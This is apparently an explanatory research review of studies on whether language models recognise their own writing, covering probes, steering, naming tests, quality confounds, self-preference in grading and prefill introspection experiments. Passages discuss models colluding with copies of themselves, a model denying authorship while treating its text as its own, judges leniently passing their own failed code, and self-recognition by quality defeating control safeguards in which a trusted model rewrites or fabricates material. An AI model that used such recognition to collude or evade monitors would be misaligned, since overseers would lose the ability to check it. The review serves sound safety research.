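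### Marking text by steering

In the second kind of experiment, the researchers steered a model with one of two random vectors while it wrote. Each vector changed only 0.3% of the numbers in the residual stream, so the text still read normally. They then trained a more complex classifier to tell from the activations which vector they had used. On whole texts, its F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, was at least 99% for the two largest models and between 84% and 96% for the smaller ones.

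These results concern a signature that the researchers added, which the conference summary of *LLM Self-Recognition* compares to an invisible watermark. Both texts come from the same model, so the classifier isn't identifying the model's own style, and the high scores shouldn't count as evidence that models recognise their unaltered writing.

When an unsteered copy of the model read the marked text, its activations shifted towards the vector that had been present during writing. Checking which of the two vectors the activations resembled more, with no trained classifier, identified the right one for 84.6% of texts. A model's state while writing can leave a trace in the words and partly return when the model reads them. In principle this could help a model detect its own text, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would use this trace to identify the text as its own.

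### Does information count if the model doesn't use it?

*LLM Self-Recognition* concludes that language models have strong self-recognition capabilities. Its evidence doesn't meet the two-part requirement, because the model never has to decide which texts are its own. The researchers tell the classifier which texts the model wrote, and the classifier applies that label to new ones. Suppose a brain scan could show whether someone was reading their own unsigned typescript, even when the reader didn't know. We would say that something about the typescript had registered with the reader, but that the person running the scan had recognised it.

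Information inside a model can matter even if the model's answers don't use it. A model that fails to recognize its own text when asked directly may still be able to use the same information with a different prompt or a little training. It could also act on the information without reporting it. If the worry is that models will collude with copies of themselves, a model that treated its own text differently but denied writing it would be more troubling than one that answered correctly.

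Information that researchers can read from a model's activations may have little effect on what the model does. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports an example in Llama 3.1 70B. The model's uncertainty about the next token was easy to read from its activations, but pushing the activations along the directions used to read it barely changed that uncertainty. In contrast, pushing them along the directions for how surprising the last token had been, towards low surprise, made the model more certain about what came next. The model evidently uses this information about surprise, which may help explain why it is less uncertain when it reads its own text.

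A model may use information elsewhere but not in its answer about authorship. When the model had to report whether someone else had written the opening of its reply, the researchers could change its verdict by altering the activations that carried what it had been about to say. They then split the alteration into a part along the uncertainty and surprise directions and a remainder. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole change.

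It seems reasonable to count an internal signal towards self-recognition if the model treats the text it marks as its own, even if its answers don't claim authorship. A classifier's success doesn't meet this standard. The drop in uncertainty comes closer because it appears even when the model isn't told who wrote the text, but a reader can be confident about a familiar style without taking it for their own. The self-recognition vector is the best candidate so far because the chat model uses it to claim authorship, although it is only weakly related to whether those claims are true.

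Researchers could use self-preference to test whether a model treats text as its own, without asking it about authorship. They could have Llama's chat version grade pairs of equally good summaries, one its own and one by another assistant, then repeat the grading with the self-recognition vector removed while the model reads them. If its preference for its own summaries shrank and its other judgements of quality stayed the same, the model would have been treating those summaries as its own.

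## Ten models asked which of them wrote a text

Outside researchers can't see the activations of commercial models such as GPT-5, so they rely on the models' answers. In October 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and three colleagues at the University of Chicago published a broad test of this kind in *Know Thyself?*. They asked ten chat models about texts the ten had written, and concluded that models consistently fail to recognise their own output.

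The ten models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, and four models from Chinese companies: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3 235B. Their developers have all released stronger models since. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 general prompts such as "Explain the importance of biodiversity conservation." This produced two collections of 1,000 texts each, and every model judged every text.

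In the yes/no task, the model saw a text and the question "Did you generate this text?" In the naming task, it saw a text and a list of the ten models, and had to choose the most likely author. Neither task included the prompt that the text answered.

### Worse than always answering "no"

Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. No model scored above 90.0% on either collection, and the lowest scores were 47.9% and 11.4%.

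Accuracy fell on longer texts, which Bai and colleagues find counterintuitive because longer texts should offer more clues to style. Much of the fall came from one model, Gemini. It was the only model that mostly answered "yes" to the long texts, so the score of 11.4% must be Gemini's. It scored at least 47.9% on the short texts, so it accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the drop in the average.

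In the naming task, the models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The paper reports accuracies of 10.3% and 10.9%, but its introduction and results section match them to the short and long texts in opposite ways. The p-values in the appendix fit the introduction, which gives 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones. Those p-values also treat each result as 1,000 guesses, although ten models judging 1,000 texts make 10,000. The guesses weren't independent, because all ten models judged the same texts. If they had been, 10.9% would be hard to explain by chance, but a lead of 0.9 percentage points would still be tiny.

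The models mostly guessed one of the three GPT models or Claude, which together had written 40% of the texts. These four received 97.7% of the guesses on the long texts and 94.0% on the short ones. Only four models ever named themselves on the long texts, and only five did on the short ones. GPT-4.1 always identified itself, but this isn't much evidence of recognition, because the models as a group named GPT-4.1 far too often, whoever had written the text.

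### Why 90% is a hard score to beat

Let *t* be the share of its own texts that a model claims, and *f* the share of other models' texts that it claims. Its accuracy in the yes/no task is then

accuracy = 0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *f*).

The score is above 90% only if *t* is more than nine times *f*. A model that is three times as likely to claim its own text as to claim another model's has detected something in its own text and correctly attributed it to itself, but it still scores lower than a model that ignores the texts and always answers "no".

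For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to 30% of its own texts and 10% of the others. It correctly claims 30 of its own 100 texts and correctly rejects 810 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 84%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 30% and 90%, or 60%. If that result holds up over enough texts, the model has a modest but real ability to tell its own texts from the others.

Bai and colleagues knew that accuracy rewards a model for answering "no", so they also reported F1 scores. *F1* combines precision (the share of claimed texts that really are the model's own) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims). All the F1 scores were below 30%, which they take as further evidence of failure. But low F1 scores are also compatible with some recognition, as these hypothetical models show:

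| "Yes" to own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 84% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 46% | 58% | 72% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 18% |

The model in the worked example has an F1 score of 27%, so it would have counted as a failure on this measure too. A model with a balanced accuracy of 72% can still have an F1 score of only 30%, because the other models wrote nine times as many texts as it did, and even at a moderate rate, its false claims can far outnumber its correct ones.

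The reported results are enough to estimate balanced accuracy for some of the ten models. Gemini seems to have failed on the long texts. Its accuracy was 11.4%, so its balanced accuracy was at most 50.8%, which it would have reached by claiming all 100 of its own texts and rejecting 14 of the other 900.

GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes", so their balanced accuracy must also be close to 50%, which doesn't show whether they could tell the texts apart. Some of GPT-5's recorded "no" answers may have been empty replies or refusals. The researchers limited replies to 50 tokens and counted a reply as "yes" if it contained that word, so anything else would presumably have counted as "no". GPT-5's hidden reasoning counts towards such limits, and in *Style, Not Self* GPT-5 sometimes used up a much larger allowance without producing any code.

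GLM is harder to judge because it claimed nearly half of all the texts, which fits both the third and fourth rows of the table. A model that claims that many texts could have a balanced accuracy anywhere from chance to about 72% with an F1 score no higher than 30%.

### The right phrase and the wrong name

Four of the models provided some of their reasoning, and one example from GPT-5 shows unusually clearly that a model can detect a real feature of a style but attribute it to the wrong author. GPT-5 noticed that a text used the pattern "not merely X but Y" and took this as a sign of Claude, but Gemini had written the text. The researchers' counts showed that Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the long texts, while Claude used it much less.

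Other assignments had more to do with reputation than with style. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top models and associated them with good writing. Claude suggested that Chinese models might have "slightly different patterns". GLM inferred from the word "flash" in Gemini's name that the model might favour speed over depth. A model that reasons like this matches how good a text seems to how highly it ranks each name, so it can fail to name itself as the author of a good text if it doesn't rank its own name highly.

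Stated reasons don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the lopsided choices could have other causes. Models may name GPT and Claude because their training data contains more about them. The three GPT models and Claude were also the first four names in the printed list, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling it, so some of the models may have favoured the top of the list.

A test with computer code makes it less likely that position alone explains the results. In *Style, Not Self*, GPT-5.3-Codex saw pairs of Python solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with the order of the names shuffled. When asked which one Opus had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time. Gemini's solutions nearly always included a docstring, a short description of what the code does, and Opus's almost never did. GPT-5.3-Codex could tell the two styles apart, but it usually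 attributed the documented code to Opus.

This might have been a reasonable stereotype, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 included docstrings in 98% of its solutions. It might also have come from attributing the more polished code to the more prestigious name. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in both, the expectation attached to the name is wrong for this particular model.

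### Knowing a style without knowing a name

The naming task requires more than self-recognition. A model has to notice a style, know that the style is its own, know its own name, and find that name on the list. Someone with amnesia might recognise their own handwriting but be unable to give their name. A model in that position would meet the two-part requirement for self-recognition and still fail the naming task.

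GPT-5 seems to have had trouble recognizing its own name. In one piece of reasoning, it dismissed "gpt-5" as unreal on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model's training data usually ends before its release, so the data may contain little about the name it will be sold under. GPT-5 could therefore have been able to detect its style perfectly and still have ruled itself out as the author.

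To check whether the models knew what they were, the researchers asked each one "Who are you?" ten times. Every model except GLM named the right family each time. GLM called itself Claude in half of its answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap between family and exact name in four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked about their identity, none gave its exact name, but they gave the right family in 314 of about 320 trials.

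Bai and colleagues argue that knowing the family should have been enough for every model outside the GPT family, because the list had only one model from each of the other families. This is a fair objection to explaining the results by names alone. Gemini could identify itself as Gemini, so it could have picked the only Gemini on the list. But the question was which of "these models" wrote the text, and it didn't mention that the model answering was one of them. A model that could identify itself may therefore not have used that information.

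GLM's confusion may also explain why it claimed so many texts in the yes/no task. The researchers suggest that it often took itself to be Claude, associated Claude with good writing, and so claimed text that seemed good. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models describe their identity consistently. Models that claimed another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

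Newer models still rarely name the exact model that wrote a text, even when they can identify the leading labs. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, which gave no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for nearly every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab. GPT-6.1 Sol was both a judge and one of the 34 writers, with about 75 texts in the collection. It named the exact model for 0.1% of all the texts, or two or three, so it correctly named itself as the writer of at most three of its own.

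Naming the right lab doesn't require self-recognition either, since Fable 5.2 identified OpenAI's and Google's texts about as well as Anthropic's. Its reasons were more specific than those Bai and colleagues found. For instance, it associated spaces around dashes with Claude and a missing Oxford comma with GPT.

A simple experiment could test whether a model fails to identify its own texts because it doesn't know its name or because it doesn't recognize its style. Researchers could repeat the naming task after telling each model exactly which one it is, and again after giving it a false name. If the true name led a model to pick itself for more of its own texts but not for more of the others', then it had lacked the name. If it claimed more texts regardless of who wrote them, or claimed texts that fit the reputation of a false name, then it was relying on what it believed about the name.

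### The case for a real failure

Confusion about names can't explain the yes/no results as easily, because the question "Did you generate this text?" contains no names. Caution probably explains some of them. GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is sensible for a model that has no memory of writing the text and doesn't know how many of the texts are its own. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition so they don't appear self-conscious. But these explanations aren't evidence that a model that answers "no" actually recognizes the text as its own.

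The naming results also support the researchers in one respect, because the models' bias towards famous names doesn't account for the whole failure. A model that knew all ten styles perfectly, but still named one of the four GPT and Claude models in 97.7% of its answers, could have scored as high as 42.3%. The ten models scored about 10%, the same as if they had chosen at random among those four names. They also did badly on texts that GPT and Claude models had written, where the bias should have done less harm. Three of the four names were OpenAI's, so some of these errors may have been confusions between closely related models, but the models did no better in a small preliminary experiment where they had to name only the family.

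The researchers also repeated both tasks after telling the models that one of the ten had written the text. The results barely changed, apart from some improvement in GPT-4.1's F1 score. The researchers consider the test with this hint a best case for the models, and conclude that the problem isn't just the prompt.

The hint seems too weak to support that conclusion. In the naming task, the prompt already listed the candidates, so the hint added almost nothing. In the yes/no task, the hint gave the ten names but didn't identify which model was being asked or state that each had written a tenth of the texts. GPT-5 might again have reasoned that one of the listed models didn't exist.

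### Tests with a fairer measure

The texts probably contained differences that could show which model wrote them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models, including an earlier version of DeepSeek V3, and it correctly identified which of the five wrote a new text 97.1% of the time. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which the ten models didn't have, so this result doesn't show that they could have used the same differences. But it makes it unlikely that they failed because chat models all write alike.

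St. Amand and colleagues ran a yes/no test that avoids the 90% problem. They told each model that it had written half of the texts, showed it the request that each text answered, and scored it by balanced accuracy. They also adjusted for how highly people rate each model's writing, since models tend to claim the better text. After this adjustment, three models from the earlier test scored 60.1% (GPT-4.1), 51.7% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 49.9% (Kimi K2, which scored 54.6% when it could reason first). Of the 23 set-ups with an adjusted score, 19 were reliably above chance, mostly by a few points.

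GPT-4.1 evidently has a small ability to recognise its own text, which the earlier conclusion would rule out. The tests used different texts and rival models, so comparing them can't show which change brought out the ability.

Balanced accuracy doesn't always reveal an ability that raw accuracy hides. *Style, Not Self* also used balanced accuracy when it asked five models whether they had written a piece of code, and the scores ranged only from 49% to 58%. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, mostly because some models claimed far more code than others. Grok 4 Fast had the highest balanced accuracy, on a benchmark where it claimed 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models'. On another benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a raw accuracy of 65.7%, slightly below the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "no". GPT-5 never answered "yes" and declined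 to answer for 5% to 10% of the items, usually explaining that it couldn't know.

The most favourable result for self-recognition comes from *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), in which models wrote political analyses in assigned roles. Without training for the task, a Claude model identified which model wrote each text with an average F1 score of 70.4%, where chance was 20%. It recognised 79.1% of its own texts, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral judge, scored only about 24%, so the task wasn't easy for every capable model.

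The paper treats Claude's higher score on its own texts as evidence of self-recognition. The score could also mean that Claude answered "Claude" more readily than the other names, as it did on the long texts in *Know Thyself?*. Telling these explanations apart also requires the share of other models' texts that Claude claimed as its own. Even if that share was low, Claude might have recognized Claude's style the way it recognized GPT's, without knowing that the style was its own.

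## Quality as a stand-in for authorship

GLM-4.5 may have claimed so many texts because they seemed good enough to be its own. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues suspected that ten older models did much the same. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, they describe a test based on the security questions companies use to check a customer's identity.

### Security questions written by models

A good security question is one that only the right person can answer, such as the name of their kindergarten teacher. Nobody knew what the equivalent would be for a language model, so Davidson and colleagues had the models write the questions. The test had three steps:

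1. Each model designed a prompt whose answer would help it tell another instance of itself from a different model.
2. All ten models answered the questions in new conversations, without knowing what the answers were for.
3. Each model saw a question with two, three or five of the answers, always including its own, and had to pick the one it had generated.

The ten models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Cohere's Command R+. Each wrote 500 questions. The researchers took a sample, removed answers that revealed a model's name or developer, and kept the 50 to 200 questions from each model that still had answers from all ten. They also varied the order of the answers. Each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts.

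Some of the questions had no right answer. One asked for an entity of any kind and three of its unique powers, which could suit a model that can predict what it tends to make up. But Gemini's question, for example, was how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The models' answers ranged from three to eight, and only GPT-4 gave the correct answer, three. Any model that looks for the best answer to this question will choose GPT-4's, whether or not it is GPT-4.

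The researchers ran the test with answers of any length, and again after telling the models to use at most 100 or 250 words, in case long answers put the smaller models at a disadvantage. The answers clustered tightly around the limits. Some scores shifted, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Ten models with similar tastes

Some models chose their own answers more often than chance, and others much less often. The results for individual pairs help explain this. With no length limit, Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, so both usually picked Opus's answer. Across the ten models, each tended to choose the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was its own. They roughly agreed on the ranking, which resembled that of public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception.

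The average accuracy for Opus and GPT-3.5 is 59%. Unlike in the example of the terse and the verbose model, this doesn't show that the two followed different rules, because GPT-3.5 may just have followed the same rule less consistently. If Opus's answers are better, and Opus picks them 88% of the time while GPT-3.5 picks them 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 is right 30% of the time and the average is 59% without any self-knowledge. Some inconsistency is likely, because many of the models also chose answers by position. Opus leaned towards the last answer and Llama 3 8B towards the first, and these habits got stronger as the answers got longer. The evidence would be more convincing if two models, compared with each other, each chose their own answers more than half the time.

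Davidson and colleagues ran two more checks that suggest the models were choosing by quality. When they asked the models which answer they *preferred*, the pattern was much the same as when they asked which one the models had written. They also hid the questions and paired answers to unrelated questions, and many of the models' choices moved towards 50%. A model that knew its own style should still have picked out its own answers fairly well, whereas one looking for the better answer would struggle, because it's hard to say whether a decent poem is better than a decent explanation of quantum computing.

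There are also some signs that the models used more specific cues. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment to the user, and Opus often began by half-refusing the request. With the 100-word limit, Llama 3 70B picked its own answer 67% of the time when the answer had neither feature, 80% when it had an opening remark and 88% when it had a refusal. The figures for Opus were 62%, 82% and 75%. The models could know that they have these habits. But they did no better on questions they had written than on other models' questions, which suggests they had little idea of how they differed from other models.

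To compare the tests with two, three and five answers, the researchers assume that a judge gives each answer a random score and picks the highest. The scores all have a standard deviation of 1. Rivals' answers average 0 and the judge's own answers average *X*, so that with two answers

accuracy = Φ(*X*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *X* is 1, the judge is right 76% of the time with two answers and about 49% of the time with five, where guessing would give 20%. For many of the models, the three tests agreed closely after this conversion. But the assumption that all rivals' answers score alike can't be right if the models rank their rivals. So *X* probably measures how much a judge likes its own answers compared with the average rival's, whatever the reason.

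Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead models to equate "self" with "best". Developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer, so the model may treat any answer that fits those preferences as its own, even one it would almost never have produced. If the human raters used by different developers have similar tastes, this would also explain why the models ranked each other similarly. The researchers present this as a conjecture, and they had no objective measure of which answers were best.

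### Claiming the better text

Two years later, St. Amand and colleagues did have a measure of quality, though a rough one. They used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings are on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A model with a rating *D* points above its rival's should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

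Suppose a judge always claims the better of two texts, and its idea of "better" matches the voters'. It will then claim its own text exactly as often as the voters would prefer it:

| Rival's rating compared with the judge's | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 points lower | 76% |
| 100 points lower | 64% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 points higher | 36% |
| 200 points higher | 24% |

A researcher who tests this judge against the first three rivals will find an average accuracy of 63% and may conclude that it recognises its own text. The average is 37% against the last three rivals and 50% against all five. The judge follows the same rule each time and never uses any knowledge of how it writes, so its average score mostly reflects which rivals the researcher picked.

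Judging authorship by quality makes strong models look better at self-recognition than they are, because most of the models they are compared with are weaker. It may also partly explain why Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Recognition follows the ratings

St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran three models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 set-ups. Every model answered the same 250 prompts. Of these, 100 were requests people had made to chatbots, 50 asked for a summary of a wikiHow article, 50 were programming tasks, and 50 were sensitive questions, such as how to fake a bank statement to get a loan.

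The judge saw either one text or a pair, placed in the user's message or presented as the judge's own earlier replies in the conversation. In the second case, the user explained that another model's text had replaced one of the replies, or might have. The researchers asked about authorship in all four of these formats, and about quality in two more, with the texts in the user's message.

They showed each pair in both orders and used balanced accuracy for the single texts, also swapping which digit meant "yes".

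The results fit the rule of claiming the better text quite well. With pairs in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more on every kind of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, two of the models with lower ratings, fell significantly below 50% on several. The straight line that best fits the data for this format is roughly

accuracy = 60% + 15% × (*D*/100),

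where *D* is the judge's rating minus the author's. An average judge on this line is right 75% of the time against a rival 100 points weaker, and 45% of the time against one 100 points stronger. The slope is very close to what the rule predicts, since in the example above the judge's accuracy changes by 14 points over the first 100 rating points.

Individual results vary a lot around this line. Depending on the format, the rating gap explains 23% to 34% of the variation in a judge's accuracy on one kind of prompt. The slope is shallower for single texts, at about 5 to 6 points per 100, but half of this difference comes from the scoring. Half of a single-text score depends on the judge's verdicts on its own texts, which the rival can't affect.

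The researchers also compared the models' answers about authorship with their answers about quality. When judging pairs of texts, the models that most often said they had written their own text also most often called it better. Depending on the kind of prompt, one measure explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. For single texts, the figure ranged from 4% to 75%.

This correlation is weaker evidence for the quality rule than it looks, because it would also appear if a model recognised its own text and preferred it for that reason. The Arena ratings don't have this problem, because they come from people. If models recognised their own writing, there would be no obvious reason for them to deny having written it when the other text came from a model that people rate more highly.

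### What remains at equal ratings

The same line gives an estimate of how well each judge would do against a rival with the same rating, where claiming the better text shouldn't help. These are some of the estimates for texts in the user's message:

| Judge | Pairs | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
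| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all 23 set-ups with a rating | 59.9% | 54.0% |

When texts were shown in pairs, 21 of the 23 set-ups scored above 50%, 17 of them reliably. When the texts appeared as the judge's own earlier replies, all 12 set-ups with a rating scored above 50% in pairs, but all were within five points of chance with single texts. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that quality is a dominant confound but not a complete explanation, and that some models have a practical ability to recognise their own text.

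The estimate of 64.3% for Llama 3.1 8B should be treated with caution. Its Arena rating is 1211, and the next lowest in the study is 1293, so it was never compared with a model rated equal or lower. The estimate comes from extending a straight line, with a slope shared by all the judges, to a point where this judge has no data. A second analysis used only pairs of models rated within 20 points of each other. Some judges still beat chance, with Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best in pairwise comparisons. But few closely rated pairs were available, and many were models from the same developer.

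An overall rating can also miss differences in quality on a particular task. Qwen 3.0 80B scored about 95% on the wikiHow summaries, where the prompt asked for a "very long and detailed" paragraph. If Qwen wrote the longest and most detailed summaries, it could have passed by picking the one that best followed the instructions, even against models with much higher ratings. The researchers didn't control for length or for whether an answer was correct.

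St. Amand and colleagues' published data could settle part of this without a new experiment. Every model judged its own text against every other model's, so we can check whether both models in any pair chose their own text more than half the time. A shared idea of quality can't easily produce that result, even if Arena ratings measure quality poorly.

### A rule that any model can follow

Quality differs from length as a cue, although both are simple and both mislead some models. A long-winded model and a terse one that know their own habits will draw opposite conclusions from a text's length.

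The rule "the better one is mine" is the same for every model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B can both follow it, and given the same two texts, they will mostly claim the same one, so at least one of them will usually be wrong. The rule includes nothing about the model using it, so it fails the condition that a model's interpretation of a cue should follow from that model's actual outputs.

A model could in principle use quality in a way that depended on self-knowledge. If a weak model knew that it was weak, it would do well to claim the *worse* text, at least when most of its rivals were stronger. Its accuracy against much stronger rivals would then be high, because the worse text would nearly always be its own. In the results for pairs, accuracy instead keeps falling as the rival gets stronger, as it would if the weaker models took themselves to be good writers and claimed the better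 text.

The choices of a strong model like Claude Opus 4.1 are harder to interpret. It might claim the better text as its own because it knows that it writes well, or because it would claim the better text however well or badly it wrote. Its scores can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same choices. The weaker models' mistakes make the second more likely, unless only strong models have this kind of self-knowledge.

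More charitably, a model that claims the better text may know what it has been trained to aim for, if Davidson and colleagues are right about post-training. A weak model could have this kind of self-knowledge even if it can't write that well. An amateur pianist who hears two recordings and wrongly claims the better one may know exactly how they were trying to play, but they have still failed to recognise their own playing, just as the model has failed to recognise its own text.

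Judging authorship by quality could still matter for safety, where it may be enough for a model to identify its own text correctly. Some proposed safeguards have a weaker, trusted model rewrite part of what a stronger, untrusted model has produced, or write fake material to test how the stronger model behaves. St. Amand and colleagues point out that differences in quality alone may be enough to defeat these safeguards. A model that disowns any text below its usual standard could notice the rewritten part without knowing anything else about its own style.

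### Training can reverse the claim

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, and the ability transferred better in some than in others. After training on the other formats, Qwen 3.0 30B improved by an average of 56 percentage points on the ordinary pairwise question, Llama 3.1 8B by 7 and GPT-OSS 20B by 2. When they trained on one subject and tested on others, Llama gained 54 points on the sensitive questions, while Qwen lost 28.

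A gain of 56 points means the model started at 44% or less, which is below chance. So before the training, Qwen picked the rival's text more often than its own. Part of what it learned may have been to stop identifying the preferred text as its own, which wouldn't require detecting anything new about its own style.

False training produced an even larger change. The researchers trained Qwen on chatbot conversations to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, then tested it on the sensitive questions. Its score rose by 95 points. If the score counts a claim to GPT-OSS's text as correct, as the training did, Qwen claimed that text at most 5% of the time before and at least 95% of the time afterwards. It must have been able to tell the two apart all along, and the training reversed which one it called its own. (This was probably an easy pair to tell apart, because GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of these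 questions.)

Training models to claim their own text also made them prefer it. When asked which of two texts was better, models chose their own more often after training, by 25 points in the median case. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places after training on pairs of conversations, and Qwen moved its own up by 0.45. Llama moved its own answers down in five of seven training runs. The researchers didn't check whether the new rankings were more accurate than the old ones, so a model that ranks its own answers higher isn't necessarily making a mistake.

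### Is favouring one's own text a sign of recognising it?

If models favour their own text because they recognise it, self-preference could reveal recognition even in a model that denies authorship. But a model may also favour its own text because the text is good, or because it can't judge the task well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore looks only at comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose. It measures how much probability the judge puts on that answer, then substitutes another model's losing answer and measures again. About a tenth of the bias remains after this correction, and it is uneven. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by 23 percentage points, while GPT-4 put 18 to 23 points less on its own inferior news summaries than on other models'. Those summaries came from the same two collections in which GPT-4 had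 earlier recognised its own writing, so recognition doesn't always come with self-preference. The paper also repeats an experiment by Mahbub and Feng, who use synonyms and paraphrases to disguise an author's style. There, two of the three judges showed no self-preference after the correction, and the third showed 6.5 points.

Other results suggest a closer link between self-recognition and self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check outputs against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate for unrelated models' failed outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the programming tests that its own code had failed, but only about 2% of those that other developers' models had failed. Quality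 explains part of this, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. The researchers also asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On medical answers it was 1.01 against 0.78, and on a test of following instructions it was 1.16 against 1.09, a difference small enough to be chance.

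The quality rule would produce the split by recognition even if recognising a text didn't make a judge more lenient. A judge that takes good code to be its own will both claim and pass a program it believes is correct. Bias can also arise without any view about authorship, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the program. Pombal and colleagues could test the first possibility by making the same split for outputs the judge *didn't* write. If judges are just as lenient towards texts they wrongly claim, the leniency is associated with the claim, or with the impression of quality behind it, and actual authorship adds nothing. Until someone runs this test, self-preference is at best weak evidence that a model recognises its own text, even when researchers have controlled for quality.

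## Recognising one's own output without a characteristic style

In nearly all the tests so far, a model reads a finished text in a new conversation and has to judge from how it is written whether the text is its own. People can also recognise their writing in other ways. A single word shows no style, but someone who sees "batteries" on a shared shopping list may know they wrote it because they remember needing batteries or because they put a star beside everything they added. Researchers have tested whether language models can recognise their own text in similar ways, by comparing it with what they had been about to write or by leaving themselves a mark.

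### A word the model didn't choose

Some chat systems let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, called a *prefill*, for the model to continue. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses prefills to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell their own words from someone else's. The author asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that it was an accident.

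That answer shows little by itself, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" is an odd response to a crooked painting. The model might have reread the sentence and worked out that it wouldn't have said "bread", or it might have checked its earlier activations, which would partly preserve what it had been about to say.

To find out, the author changed the model's activations but not the text. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. This gave him a vector for each word, including "bread". He added the "bread" vector to the model's activations on the sentence about the painting, before the prefilled "bread", and asked the same question.

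With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. When it accepted the word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The drop was measured against adding the vector for an unrelated word or adding no vector, whichever was the stricter comparison. Adding the right vector after the prefill, on the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model was therefore relying on something it had computed before the word appeared, and the vector was not just making "bread" seem more acceptable at the moment of answering.

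The author tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the others showed some effect. The paper's success rate of about 20% for Opus 4.1 comes from a different experiment, in which the model had to notice and name an added concept. The ranking uses each model's best result over five strengths of the vector and many layers. This somewhat inflates every model's result, since the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck, and 50 trials leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

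The author warns that these abilities are unreliable, that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and that models don't encounter added vectors in normal use. He also notes that the vectors may carry meanings he didn't intend. This matters here because adding the "bread" vector might make the sentence itself seem to be about bread. The model could then accept "bread" as a sensible answer without consulting any intention. The experiment shows that the model used its earlier activations, but not that those activations amounted to a plan.

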